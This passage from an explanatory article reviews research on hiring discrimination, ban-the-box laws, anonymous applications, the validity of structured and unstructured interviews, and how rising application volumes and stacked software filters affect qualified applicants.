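The ethnic average combines very different groups. Applicants of Middle Eastern or North African origin got 41% fewer positive replies, while Hispanic applicants, mostly in US experiments, faced almost no penalty. Appearance can only affect replies where the employer sees a photograph or something similar, which is more common in some countries than in others. The penalty for sexual orientation may partly be a penalty for activism, because researchers usually signal orientation by listing membership of a gay rights organisation. Kline and colleagues listed high school LGBTQ clubs instead and found no significant average penalty.

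Averages like these are probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish a small study if it finds a large gap. Lippens (2025), in *The cyclicality of hiring discrimination*, corrected for this in a reanalysis of about 1.4 million applications. He estimated how much the reported gap grows as studies become less precise, and used that to calculate the gap a very precise study would have found. Many gaps shrank. After he also adjusted for differences in how and where researchers ran the studies, the penalty for Asian applicants fell to about 7% and could have been zero. The groups that appeared to face the most severe discrimination still included several ethnic minorities, older workers, and applicants with disabilities or criminal records.

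Lippens also found that some discrimination rises with unemployment. In Western Europe, ethnic minorities' callbacks relative to the majority's fell by about 7% for each percentage point of unemployment above the level at which job seekers and vacancies balance. The figure for older workers worldwide was similar. One likely reason is that rejecting applicants out of prejudice makes jobs harder to fill when workers are scarce. But he found no such pattern for racial discrimination in North America, and the simple correlation between discrimination and unemployment across all groups was too weak to rule out chance.

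Employers also appear to discriminate by race more than landlords do. Devos, Lippens and colleagues (2026), in *Different Market, Same Treatment?*, compared experiments in hiring and rental housing and estimated that the racial gap was about 15% larger in hiring, or 7% after correcting for publication bias. They suggest that prejudice matters more in hiring because the employer, its staff and its customers will spend time with the person. Landlords discriminated more than employers against applicants from poorer backgrounds, probably because landlords worry about unpaid rent.

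### Why the average gender gap is close to zero

Employers discriminate by gender, but some favour men and others favour women. Among the 108 companies, the average difference in contact rates between men and women was almost zero, but the standard deviation between companies was 2.7 percentage points, larger than for race. Clothing shops tended to prefer women, and wholesalers of durable goods tended to prefer men.

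Whether employers favour men or women depends largely on who already does the job. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) combined 37 US experiments with 243,202 applications and found no significant gender gap overall. But the more women worked in an occupation, the more employers favoured female applicants. The occupation's pay, prestige and skill level made no significant difference. Men applying for nursing jobs got slightly under half as many callbacks as women. The estimates for engineering, manufacturing and maintenance favoured men, but each was based on few applications and could be due to chance. IZA World of Labor reports that women faced an overall penalty in experiments before 2009 but have faced no significant penalty since then, even in male-dominated jobs.

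The advantage for women in female-dominated occupations appeared among white applicants but not among Black ones. Park and Oh warn that their estimates for Black applicants are imprecise. Kline and colleagues' results are consistent with this pattern, since the penalty for a Black name in their experiment was 1.4 points larger for women than for men.

### Age, disability, unemployment and criminal records

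Kline and colleagues found a penalty of only 0.6 points for applicants over 40, but their oldest applicant was 58. In an experiment published in 2019, the economists David Neumark, Ian Burn and Patrick Button sent more than 40,000 applications, including some for applicants near retirement age. Employers hiring for administrative jobs called back 14.4% of women aged about 30 and 7.6% of women aged about 65. The evidence for men was weaker. It is hard to make a 65-year-old and a 30-year-old equal on paper, because an older applicant with only a few years of experience looks as if she is hiding something. The researchers therefore gave some older applicants short work histories and others full careers, and older women were called back less often in both cases.

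Disability raises a similar problem, since some disabilities do affect some jobs. Schwitter, Chatzitheochari and Liebe reviewed 69 experiments on disability and hiring and found significant callback gaps that varied widely in size. A 2018 study by Mason Ameri and colleagues dealt with the problem well by applying only for accounting jobs. The cover letters in its roughly 6,000 applications mentioned a spinal cord injury, Asperger's syndrome or no disability. Neither condition should stop someone from keeping accounts, yet employers showed interest in 26% fewer of the applicants who disclosed one. The gap was concentrated among small private firms, many of which the main US disability law doesn't cover.

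Long unemployment can also count against applicants. In *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo sent about 12,000 résumés to some 3,000 openings in 100 US cities and varied how long each applicant had been jobless. The callback rate fell from roughly 7% after one month without work to about 4% after eight months, and changed little after that. The drop was larger where jobs were plentiful. They conclude that employers treat a long spell without work as a sign of a weak worker, but give it less weight when many good workers are unemployed. Lippens found the opposite pattern for age and ethnicity in Europe, so a strong job market may help some rejected groups and make others look worse.

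Other researchers have found no such effect, or only a limited one. Henry Farber, Dan Silverman and Till von Wachter sent applications from college-educated women for administrative jobs and found that the length of unemployment was unrelated to callbacks. John Nunley and colleagues also found no effect of unemployment among recent graduates, although graduates working in jobs below their qualifications got fewer callbacks. In Sweden, Stefan Eriksson and Dan-Olof Rooth found a penalty only for current unemployment of nine months or more, and none for past unemployment. Employers may consider an employment gap mainly when they know little else about an applicant, but the studies differ so much that this is a guess.

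The sociologist Devah Pager measured the effect of a criminal record in Milwaukee in 2001. She sent two Black and two white young men to apply in person for 350 entry-level jobs. The men worked in pairs of the same race, and in each pair they took turns presenting a drug conviction and 18 months in prison. These are the shares who got a callback:

| | No record | Criminal record |
|---|---|---|
| White | 34% | 17% |
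| Black | 14% | 5% |

In Pager's study, white applicants with a criminal record did slightly better than Black applicants without one. Pager used real people as testers, and Bertrand and Mullainathan describe problems with earlier studies of this type. Testers know what the study is about and may behave accordingly, and with only four of them, one man's manner can affect the results. The comparison between races is more vulnerable to these problems because it compares different pairs of men, while each man applied both with and without a record. Later experiments using paper applications, which remove the effect of manner, also found a large penalty for a record.

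### Ban-the-box laws

Many US states and cities responded by forbidding employers to ask about criminal records on the application form. These "ban the box" laws, named after the box that applicants tick, still let employers check later, once they have met the applicant or made an offer.

The economists Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr tested the "ban the box" laws in New Jersey and New York City, which bar employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. They sent about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men, some before the laws took effect and some after. Where employers asked about records, applicants without one got 63% more callbacks than those with one. But among employers who had to remove the question, white applicants' callback advantage over similar Black applicants grew from 7% to 43%.

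For example, suppose an employer refuses to hire anyone with a criminal record, and that 10 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants have one. If the application has a box asking about records, the employer rejects those 40 people and considers the other 160 on their merits. Without the box, the employer estimates a 10% chance that each white applicant has a record and a 30% chance that each Black applicant does. If it won't accept a chance above 20%, it considers all the white applicants, including the 10 with records, and rejects all the Black applicants, including the 70 without. Agan and Starr believe that employers in their experiment guessed in this way and also overestimated the difference in conviction rates.

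It is less clear whether fewer Black men have jobs because of the laws. Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen estimated that the laws reduced employment among young Black men without college degrees by 3.4 percentage points. Anne Burton and David Wasser later corrected errors in the dates of the laws and found a similar effect in the government survey Doleac and Hansen had used, but no effect in a larger survey. There is also little evidence that the laws help people with criminal records get jobs. Evan Rose found that Seattle's law made almost no difference to their employment, which isn't surprising if employers reject them later in the hiring process.

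### Removing names from applications

In a French trial, applicants from immigrant families or poor neighbourhoods were less likely to get an interview when their résumés were anonymous, even though hiding race should keep employers from making guesses based on it. The public employment service ran the trial in 2010 and 2011 with about 1,000 firms that had agreed to take part. It sent half of them ordinary résumés and the other half résumés without names, addresses or other personal details. Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon compared these minority applicants with everyone else. With ordinary résumés, 1 in 10 of the minority applicants got an interview, compared with 1 in 8 of the others. With anonymous résumés, the figures were 1 in 22 and 1 in 6.

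The researchers give two explanations. Firms that volunteered were probably already treating minority applicants well, so hiding names took away those applicants' advantage, and firms that discriminated could stay out. A compulsory scheme might have worked better because it would have included those firms. Recruiters may also have made allowances when they knew an applicant's background. A gap in employment or a badly written paragraph looks less damning if the applicant grew up in a poor suburb or learned French as a second language, but an anonymous résumé hides that background.

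A trial in the Swedish city of Gothenburg had better results. Olof Åslund and Oskar Nordström Skans found that anonymous applications for public jobs raised the chance of an interview for women and for applicants of non-Western origin. Women also received more job offers, but applicants of non-Western origin did not, perhaps because employers could discriminate at the interview.

The most famous case for hiding identity comes from orchestras, many of which began auditioning musicians behind a screen in the 1970s and 1980s. In 2000, Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse compared how the same musicians fared with and without a screen. They reported that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50% and explained perhaps a quarter of the growth in women's share of orchestra places since 1970.

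The statistician Andrew Gelman and the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen argued in 2019 that the data can't support such confident claims. In the simple averages, women did worse relative to men with a screen than without one. Goldin and Rouse's explanation was that blind auditions attracted more women, including weaker players, so they compared how the same musicians did with and without a screen. But few musicians auditioned both ways, so the margins of error were large, and in semi-final rounds the screen seemed to lower women's chances. Goldin and Rouse had reported these problems, though people who cite the 50% figure rarely mention them.

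An audition behind a screen still gave the jury more information than an anonymous résumé gives an employer, because the jury could hear the musician play. An employer who hides the name but has only a thin résumé must still guess at most of what it wants to know. If it has a good sample of the applicant's work, it can learn little more from the name.

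## How well do job interviews identify good workers?

Few employers have a good sample of an applicant's work, so most rely on an interview. Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014), in *The Structured Employment Interview*, point out that an interview is often the only method employers use to assess applicants. By current estimates, an interview that asks every applicant the same job-related questions predicts job performance about twice as well as an informal conversation.

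### How researchers measure validity

Researchers measure a hiring method's predictive validity by comparing people's scores on it with ratings of their work, usually from a supervisor. Some studies test applicants, then collect ratings months later for those the employer hired. About 80% of studies test current employees instead, which is quicker.

The raw correlation from such a study is too low, partly because the ratings contain errors. When two supervisors rate the same worker, their ratings typically correlate at only 0.5 to 0.6. Researchers correct for this by dividing the raw correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If the reliability is 0.60, a raw correlation of 0.28 becomes 0.28 ÷ √0.60, or 0.36.

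The raw correlation is also too low because the people the employer rejected are missing from the data. If a firm gives applicants a test and hires the top half, the scores that remain are bunched together, which shrinks the correlation. Psychologists call this range restriction and correct for it with a formula:

corrected validity = *U* × *r* ÷ √(1 + *r*² × (*U*² − 1))

Here *r* is the correlation between scores and performance among the people hired, and *U* is the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among those hired. If a firm hires only the top-scoring half of its applicants, *U* is about 1.67, so a correlation of 0.30 among the people hired implies a correlation of about 0.46 among all applicants. The formula assumes that scores and performance are related in the same way among rejected applicants, which nobody can check unless the firm hires some of them.

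### Why the estimates fell

For more than twenty years, the standard validity figures came from *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998). *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) recalculated them and got lower numbers for most methods. In the table, an ability test measures general reasoning, and a work sample has the applicant do part of the job. The "low end" is the validity a method should exceed in about nine settings out of ten. The last column gives the gap between average white and Black scores, in standard deviations.

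| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Low end | White–Black gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.32 |
| Ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.49 |

The drop occurred mainly because earlier researchers had corrected too much for range restriction. The 1998 figure for structured interviews began as a raw correlation of 0.28, rose to 0.37 after the correction for unreliable ratings, and reached 0.51 after the correction for range restriction. Only 14 of the 245 interview studies behind that last correction reported how much the range had narrowed. The researchers applied the average from those 14 to the rest, including studies of current staff.

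But when current staff take a new test for a study, their employer had hired them by some other method. If it hired the top half of applicants, and scores on that method correlate at 0.5 with scores on the test, the spread of test scores among staff is still about 92% of the spread among applicants, compared with 60% if it had hired on the test itself. Sackett and colleagues therefore didn't correct for this narrowing, called range restriction, where they saw no sound basis for doing so. Removing the correction returned the old figure for structured interviews to 0.37, and averaging that with a newer set of studies gave 0.42.

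The figure for ability tests fell for the same reason, and because Schmidt and Hunter had used only jobs of medium complexity. The figure for work samples changed because it was based on a newer and larger collection of studies.

*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) replied that range restriction can matter in studies of current staff too. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues agreed in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), but only for cases where the employer hired a tenth of applicants or fewer and used a method that correlates above 0.70 with the one under study. They think it implausible that the average study meets both conditions. Other critics object that the revision ignores job complexity, since ability tests tend to predict performance better in more complex jobs. However, the estimates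 for the other methods also mix simple and complex jobs, so the comparison between methods is fair.

Some range restriction probably remains in the studies of current staff, so the revised figures may be slightly too low, but correcting for it is unlikely to raise them to the old ones. Sackett and colleagues also cite an analysis of 113 studies from this century that puts the validity of ability tests even lower, at 0.23, perhaps because fewer people now work in manufacturing and more jobs depend on teamwork. Structured interviews do better than unstructured ones in both the old and the revised estimates, and Levashina and colleagues count twelve meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) that all found this advantage.

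Under the revised figures, an employer also loses less validity by dropping ability tests to avoid the large racial gap in their scores. Removing the ability test from a set of six methods lowers overall validity from 0.61 to 0.56, compared with a drop from 0.66 to 0.46 under the old figures. An ability test may still be worthwhile for jobs with long and expensive training, because it predicts well who will learn.

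These figures are all for established methods. In 2023 there was no comparable body of evidence on game-based tests or on video interviews scored by software.

### From validity to false rejections

Even a perfect screen turns capable people away when openings are scarce, so a method's validity determines only how many more it rejects. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 openings and 400 of them could do the job well, and assume that:

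- interview scores and job performance both follow a bell curve;
- the capable applicants are the 400 who would perform best;
- the employer interviews everyone and hires the 100 with the highest scores;
- everyone accepts.

| How the employer chooses | Capable people hired | Capable people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 40 | 360 |
| Unstructured interview (validity 0.19) | 53 | 347 |
| Structured interview (validity 0.42) | 70 | 330 |
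| Perfect foresight | 100 | 300 |

When the employer switches from unstructured to structured interviews, it hires 17 more capable people and 17 fewer who would struggle. This is a large gain for the employer, whose share of poor hires falls from 47% to 30%. But the number of capable people it rejects falls by only 5%, because there are too few openings for most of them. With 400 openings, the same switch would cut false rejections from about 211 to 175.

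Few employers would hold 1,000 structured interviews, so most use a cheaper screen first, and its mistakes come on top of these.

### What makes an interview structured

In an unstructured interview, interviewers ask what they like and judge the answers as they see fit. A structured interview restricts both the questions and the scoring. Suppose a hotel is hiring a receptionist. It begins with a job analysis, a study of what the work requires, and finds that receptionists must often calm angry guests. It then asks every applicant to describe a time they dealt with an angry customer. The interviewers score the answer on an anchored scale, which describes what each score means. An applicant who argued with the customer gets 1, one who apologised and followed the rules gets 3, and one who found the cause and fixed it gets 5. The interviewers score each answer separately and add up the scores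 by a fixed rule.

Levashina and colleagues list 15 features that can make an interview structured, including note-taking, interviewer training and using the same interviewers for every candidate. The interviews in the studies they reviewed had about six each. Interviews described as "structured" can therefore differ greatly, which may partly explain why their validity varies so much across settings.

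Structured interviews reduce error because the employer asks every applicant the same questions and judges the answers by the same standard. Scoring several answers separately also reduces the effect of one lucky or clumsy reply. A more reliable score gives the employer less reason to rely on its beliefs about an applicant's group.

A structured interview also leaves less room for small talk and personal details, which can let prejudice influence the interviewer. In a 1998 meta-analysis, Allen Huffcutt and Philip Roth found that white applicants outscored minority applicants by 0.32 standard deviations in loosely structured interviews and by 0.23 in highly structured ones. Levashina and colleagues found almost no gap by race or sex in newer studies of structured interviews, but they had only ten to work with.

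A 2004 study by Eugene Kutcher and Jennifer Bragger provides more direct evidence of bias than these average gaps. Interviewers rated overweight applicants lower in unstructured interviews. Asking every applicant the same questions reduced the bias on its own, and adding a standard way to score the answers eliminated it.

Applicants can still charm the interviewer in a structured interview, though less easily. Interview ratings correlate with verbal tactics such as self-promotion and flattery at 0.27 in loosely structured interviews and 0.17 in highly structured ones. For smiling and eye contact, the correlation falls from 0.40 to 0.30. Applicants also post standard questions online, so later applicants may see them in advance.

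### Why unstructured interviews mislead

Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) showed in *Belief in the unstructured interview* that people can form a confident impression from meaningless answers. They asked 76 Carnegie Mellon University students to interview a fellow student for 20 minutes and predict that student's grade average for one semester. They also gave the interviewers the student's previous grade average and told them it was the best single predictor.

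In one experiment, some interviewers could ask anything, while others could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. In some of the two-answer interviews, the interviewee secretly switched to random answers halfway through, answering yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet and no otherwise. None of these interviews broke down. Interviewers who got random answers rated the value of what they had learned at 3.3 out of 4, compared with 3.0 after honest two-option answers and 3.1 after an ordinary conversation. The differences were small enough to be due to chance.

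Most of the interviewers also predicted the grades of a second student whom they hadn't met. Those predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.61, compared with 0.31 for the students they had interviewed. Repeating the previous grade average would have done best, at 0.65. Dana and colleagues suggest that the interviewers picked up many irrelevant details and gave less weight to the one relevant fact, the previous grade average.

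In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them. The interviews neither helped nor harmed their predictions, and 19 of the 32 students who saw random answers thought the answers were real. In a third experiment, 57% of 169 students said they would rather have an interview with random answers than no interview when making a prediction.

The interviewers were students predicting grades, and employers seldom have a fact about an applicant as useful as a previous grade average. An interview may therefore do less harm in hiring. But professional interviewers also tend to find explanations for whatever they see. Dana and colleagues describe a woman who arrived 25 minutes late for a job interview, thinking she was five minutes early. Nobody on the panel asked her why she was late. One interviewer was impressed by how composed she was after arriving so late,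 and she got the job.

In 1979, Texas legislators forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students late in the season, which allowed a rare test of how rejected applicants perform. The school had already turned these applicants down, largely because of unstructured interviews. By the end of medical school and a further year of training, they did not differ meaningfully from the other students in grades, clinical work, honours or dropout rates, so the school had apparently learned nothing useful about them from the interviews.

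### Choosing people with the same pastimes

Interviewers may also look for qualities other than ability. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, Rivera (2012) interviewed 120 people who hired for elite American law firms, investment banks and consulting firms, and spent nine months observing recruitment at one firm. More than half called "fit" their most important criterion in interviews, ahead of analytical thinking and communication. They usually meant similar hobbies, background and manner. About four-fifths used some version of the "airplane test", asking themselves whether they would enjoy being stranded at an airport with the candidate.

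Rivera also showed invented résumés to some recruiters. A recruiter at a law firm that prided itself on being "scrappy" rejected a candidate with good grades and relevant experience because he rowed and played lacrosse and squash. A recruiter at a more traditional bank picked the same candidate because he played lacrosse. At the firm where Rivera observed recruitment, one man did well on a business problem, but a manager turned him down because he seemed too interested in eighteenth-century literature and avant-garde film.

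The recruiters valued fit because they worked 65 hours a week or more with their colleagues, believed new staff could learn the work on the job, and hoped people who fitted in would stay longer. But they said similar colleagues made the work more enjoyable, not necessarily more productive. Pastimes like squash and rowing are easier to take up at an expensive school, so choosing people for fit can exclude applicants from poorer families even when nobody intends it.

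Their candidates had already passed a screen based on grades and university, which made it easier to assume they were capable. Employers with a more mixed pool of applicants may care less about hobbies.

### How the previous candidate affects a rating

The order in which interviewers meet candidates can distort their judgment, even when they care only about ability. *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2025) examines about 29,000 interviews for a German student grant and 8,000 at a large consulting firm. Both organisations assigned candidates to interviewers and time slots roughly at random, so a strong candidate was no more likely than a weak one to follow another strong candidate. Neither had a quota that forced interviewers to reject one good candidate after accepting another.

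Yet candidates who came after someone with a yes vote were about 15% less likely to get a yes at the grant programme, and 40% less likely at the consulting firm. Radbruch and Schiprowski measured the previous candidate's quality using independent ratings from two other evaluators. The previous candidate affected the interviewer's assessment about three times as much as the average other candidate that the interviewer saw. The effect was stronger when the two consecutive candidates were of the same sex or had studied similar subjects, and weaker after a longer break between them. This suggests that interviewers compare each candidate with whoever that candidate reminds them of.

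Interview order also affected final decisions. An extra yes vote for the previous candidate in one of a person's two interviews lowered that person's chance of success by about 20%. Telling the grant programme's interviewers about the problem didn't help. Adding independent ratings could reduce the effect, because a candidate is unlikely to be interviewed right after a strong candidate every time.

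### The case for interviews

Interviews also help applicants decide whether they want the job. An applicant can find out what the work involves and what the manager is like, and may turn down a job that would have suited her badly. Meeting the employer may also make her more committed to the job and more likely to accept an offer. To keep this conversation from influencing the rating, an employer can score the interview before taking the applicant's questions.

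For some jobs, the interview is a sample of the work. A salesperson or a social worker has to listen to strangers and answer them clearly, and a written test measures this poorly. An interview is less like the work of a warehouse worker or a programmer who seldom meets customers, so someone may interview badly and still do those jobs well. Structured interview scores are only weakly related to scores on ability and personality tests, so they add information that those tests miss.

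Interviews also let applicants explain an unusual history, such as two years away from work to care for a dying parent. The psychologist Paul Meehl called such facts "broken legs" in 1954. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg can make a better prediction for this week. Meehl argued that if people were good at spotting such facts, they would predict better than formulas overall, and they usually don't. Whether people can spot such facts reliably also matters when managers overrule test scores.

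Dana and colleagues object that Meehl's reply treats all mistakes as equally serious, when an employer might accept a few more ordinary errors to avoid one disastrous hire. They still advise employers not to use unstructured interviews, because interviewers see special facts where there are none. Employers can still learn about real ones in a structured interview by asking every applicant whether anything in their record needs explaining.

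## What happens to qualified applicants when hundreds apply for one job?

Most applicants never get an interview. In the first eight months of 2026, US employers using the hiring software Greenhouse interviewed 32 people for every 1,000 applications and hired 5, according to Greenhouse's *The Hire Standard* (2026). An employer with hundreds of applications for one job has to reject most of them based on a few facts from each, and it turns away some people it would have wanted if it had met them.

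### How many people apply

The companies that make applicant tracking systems have the best figures, because they count applications as they arrive. Greenhouse, one of these companies, counted 161.8 million applications to 9,473 employers, which received 194 applications for each person they hired. *Recruiter Productivity* (Perry, 2026) covers 109 million applications from a rival system, Ashby. Employers using Ashby received 121 applications per hire at the start of 2021, 319 at the end of 2024 and 291 in early 2026. The share of applications that led to an interview fell from 7–8% to about 4%.

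Employers on Greenhouse receive 194 applications per hire, but a third of openings there close without a hire. That works out to about 130 applications per opening, if each opening is for one person.

The averages also depend on which employers buy the software. Employ, another system, averaged 258 applications per job in 2025, up from 207 in 2024, according to HR Dive (2026). On iCIMS the average was only 31 in April 2026, according to BioSpectrum Jobs' *AI Is Reshaping Early Career Hiring Expectations, New ICIMS Data Reveals* (2026). Workday's median filled job attracted 69 applicants, up from 58 a year earlier, according to Past the Bots' *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026). Workday's figure is fairly low partly because it is a median, which a few very popular jobs raise much less than they would an average.

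Employers now get nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022, according to *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. LinkedIn (2026) also found that the US hiring rate for entry-level workers was 6% lower between December 2025 and February 2026 than a year earlier. But Recruiting Headlines' *The Entry-Level Paradox* (2026) reports that entry-level openings on iCIMS rose by 18% in April, mostly in manufacturing and retail, while applications for them fell by 9%. Graduates looking for office work and shops looking for staff may therefore both be struggling.

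### How much of the rise is due to AI

Applicants can now use AI to write a tailored application in seconds, and some tools submit applications automatically. In Workday's report, 84% of job seekers said they had used AI in their search, but that figure doesn't show how many of the extra applications are due to AI. The number of US applicants per job on LinkedIn has doubled since spring 2022, according to Fortune (2026), but employers were unusually short of workers that spring, so the number would probably have risen even without AI. Applications per job seeker have risen less, by 30% since before the pandemic, according to LinkedIn's CEO (Burleigh, 2026).

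The best academic data come from Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short online jobs. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that the average coding job there attracted 28.9 applications before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 62.7 afterwards. In the later period, 46% more people applied, each sent 23% more applications, and employers posted 17% fewer jobs, though that period was a few months shorter. So new applicants contributed more to the increase than existing ones applying more often. AI may have encouraged some of the newcomers by making applications easier to write, but these figures can't show how many.

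### Too few jobs, or the wrong people rejected

Suppose 250 people apply for one job and 100 of them could do it well. An employer that screens perfectly hires one of the 100 and rejects the other 99. An employer that picks at random has a 40% chance of hiring a capable person, so it rejects 99.6 capable applicants on average. Perfect screening is a great improvement for the employer, but it barely reduces the number of capable applicants who are rejected.

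Nearly all of those rejections are due to rationing, meaning there are fewer jobs than capable people who want them. Mis-screening, by contrast, happens when an employer hires a worse applicant over a better one, or leaves a job unfilled even though someone who could do it applied.

The number of applications per job is a poor measure of rationing. If 50 people compete for 10 jobs and each applies for five, each job gets 25 applicants on average. If they all start using AI and apply for all 10, each job gets 50 applicants, but 40 people are still left without a job. Something like this happened on Freelancer.com. An application's chance of success fell by 55%, but the share of jobs that ended in a hire fell by only 3%.

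Rationing can't explain every case of unemployment. In February 2020 the US had 7 million job openings and 5.8 million unemployed people, according to *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues from Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture. Many of those openings were in the wrong place or needed skills that the unemployed didn't have, and some openings always exist because people change jobs. But employers could have hired more people if they had been better at finding them.

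Better screening can raise total employment most directly by filling posts that would otherwise stay empty. A third of openings on Greenhouse close without a hire, but better screening could fill only some of them, because employers also close openings when their budgets or plans change. In *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*, Walker (2026) reports that 18–22% of jobs posted on Greenhouse in a typical quarter are ghost jobs, which the company isn't actively trying to fill. If all of these close without a hire, they make up more than half of the unfilled third.

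Employers could also fill posts sooner. Suppose a company has 100 posts, a quarter of its staff leave each year, and replacing each one takes 62 days, the Greenhouse average. About four posts are then empty at any time. Halving the delay would put roughly two more people in work, but a cut that large is optimistic because much of the delay comes from scheduling and approvals rather than judging applicants.

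Finally, an employer that gets better workers may find it profitable to create more posts. This is plausible but slow, and hard to measure.

### How stacked filters shrink the pool

Employers often make the first cut with several knock-out filters. Each rule may sound reasonable, but a capable applicant has to pass all of them. In this invented example, the same 250 people apply and the employer uses four filters:

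| After this rule | Capable applicants left | Other applicants left |
|---|---|---|
| No rules yet | 100 | 150 |
| Bachelor's degree | 60 | 60 |
| Five years' experience | 42 | 30 |
| No employment gap over six months | 34 | 21 |
| Names a particular program | 20 | 6 |

Each rule lets through more than half of the capable people who reach it, but together the rules reject 80 of the 100. An employer with one vacancy has little reason to object, because it has only 26 applications left to read and about three-quarters of them come from capable people, up from 40% at the start.

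If 100 capable people applied but an employer identified only 20 of them, it could not fill 30 vacancies and might complain of a skills shortage. This may partly explain why two-thirds of recruiters in the LinkedIn survey reported by Fortune said it had become harder to find qualified people while the number of applicants doubled. Recruiters may also be getting more weak applications.

Some systems rank applications instead of rejecting them, but the person in 200th place is usually still rejected in effect, because nobody reads that far. A system that matches keywords can also miss people who have the right skill but describe it differently from the job advert.

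The lists of requirements also tend to grow, as employers add new requirements and seldom remove old ones. Fuller and colleagues found that 72% of employers reused the old advert for a middle-skill job with little or no change, and only 8% wrote a new one. Yet 47% of business leaders said that half or fewer of their recent middle-skill hires met every requirement in the advert. Many of the requirements therefore can't be essential, and employers can't be using all of them as strict filters.

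### The Hidden Workers survey

For *Hidden Workers*, Fuller and colleagues surveyed 2,275 executives in the US, Britain and Germany in early 2020, and 8,720 workers a few months later. About half of the workers were "hidden", meaning they were out of work or working part-time but willing and able to do more. The others had been in that position before but now had jobs.

Of the employers, 88% said their hiring process rejected qualified high-skill candidates because they didn't match the exact criteria in the job description, and 94% said the same of middle-skill candidates. Nearly half (48%) said their software rejected middle-skill applicants who had been out of work for more than six months. Such a filter ignores the reason for the gap, so it rejects someone who was nursing a dying husband along with someone who didn't feel like working.

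The 48% applies only to employers that used software to filter or rank these applicants. In the survey, 63% of employers had recruitment software and 94% of those used it this way, so roughly 28% of all the employers surveyed used the filter for gaps.

News coverage of the report blamed software for mistakenly rejecting millions of people. ERE, a trade publication for recruiters, objected that there was no mistake, because employers chose the filters, knew they excluded capable people and kept using them. The objection is fair, and it means an employer could fix much of the problem by changing its filters. But software makes a bad rule easier to apply and harder to escape. A filter for employment gaps rejects every applicant with a seven-month gap, including strong ones for whom a recruiter might have made an exception.

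The survey also records executives' opinions about their own hiring. The 88% would include any employer that loses good candidates, whether one a year or hundreds, so it doesn't measure the share of capable applicants that employers reject. Executives don't usually exaggerate their own company's failings, which is a reason to believe that the problem is common.

The report is also known for its estimate that the US has 27 million hidden workers. Fuller and colleagues based it on government survey data from March 2020 and some modelling:

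| Group | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Working part-time but could or would like to work full-time | 63% | 17 million |
| Not looking for work but could work in the right circumstances | 33% | 9 million |
| Long-term unemployed and looking | 4% | 1 million |

Most of the 27 million already had a job, and a third weren't applying for one. The 17 million part-timers are also several times the 4.8 million people officially counted in October 2026 as working part-time because they couldn't get more hours. So it is wrong to describe the 27 million as people rejected by hiring software. Many of them needed childcare or better health before different screening could help them.

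The long-term unemployed workers in the survey had applied for an average of 44 jobs in five years and received 1.2 offers, or about one offer for every 37 applications. That rate isn't obviously worse than what other applicants faced, although Fuller and colleagues call hidden workers' success rates dismal. Employers on Ashby were receiving 121 applications for each hire in early 2021. But those were probably different kinds of job, and the survey had no comparison group of ordinary applicants.

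### How often software rejects people by itself

There seems to be no reliable public count of how many applications software rejects without a human looking at them. The Greenhouse figures show that only 75 of every 1,000 applications reach the screening stage, but not why the others don't. A filter may have rejected them, a recruiter may have glanced at them for five seconds, or the job may have been filled before anyone opened them.

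The nearest recent evidence is again about opinions. In a Greenhouse survey cited by Walker, only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people. Most therefore had at least some doubt, but the survey doesn't show whether they had ever checked. An employer could check fairly cheaply by having someone read a random sample of the applications its software rejected.

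### Do 90% of employers use AI to screen applicants?

Articles about hiring often say that about 90% of employers screen applicants with AI. Stanford HAI says this about US employers but gives no source. The World Economic Forum's *In the age of AI, are human connections the new hiring advantage?* (2026) says instead that almost 90% of companies were using "some form of AI in recruitment" in 2024, which could include a company that only uses a chatbot to write its job adverts.

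The claim about screening probably comes from *Hidden Workers*. Its summary says that more than 90% of employers surveyed used recruitment software to filter or rank candidates at the first stage. But according to its detailed results, only 63% of employers overall and 75% in the US had such software, so the 90% must be a share of the employers that had it. Multiplying the two shares gives about 59% of all employers surveyed, and about 70% of those in the US, that used software this way for middle-skill jobs.

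The survey also didn't ask about AI in today's sense. Rejecting everyone without a degree counts as filtering, and a 1990s database could do that. The executives answered in early 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT, so the 90% figure doesn't show how many employers now use language models to screen applicants, though many more probably do than in 2020.

### When AI writes the application

Employers used to learn something about an applicant from a cover letter because a good one took effort. As in Spence's account of education, the signal worked if it took capable people less effort. A good programmer could see what a job involved and write a specific letter fairly easily, while a weak one would struggle or send the same letter to everyone. Now a language model can write a specific letter for either of them.

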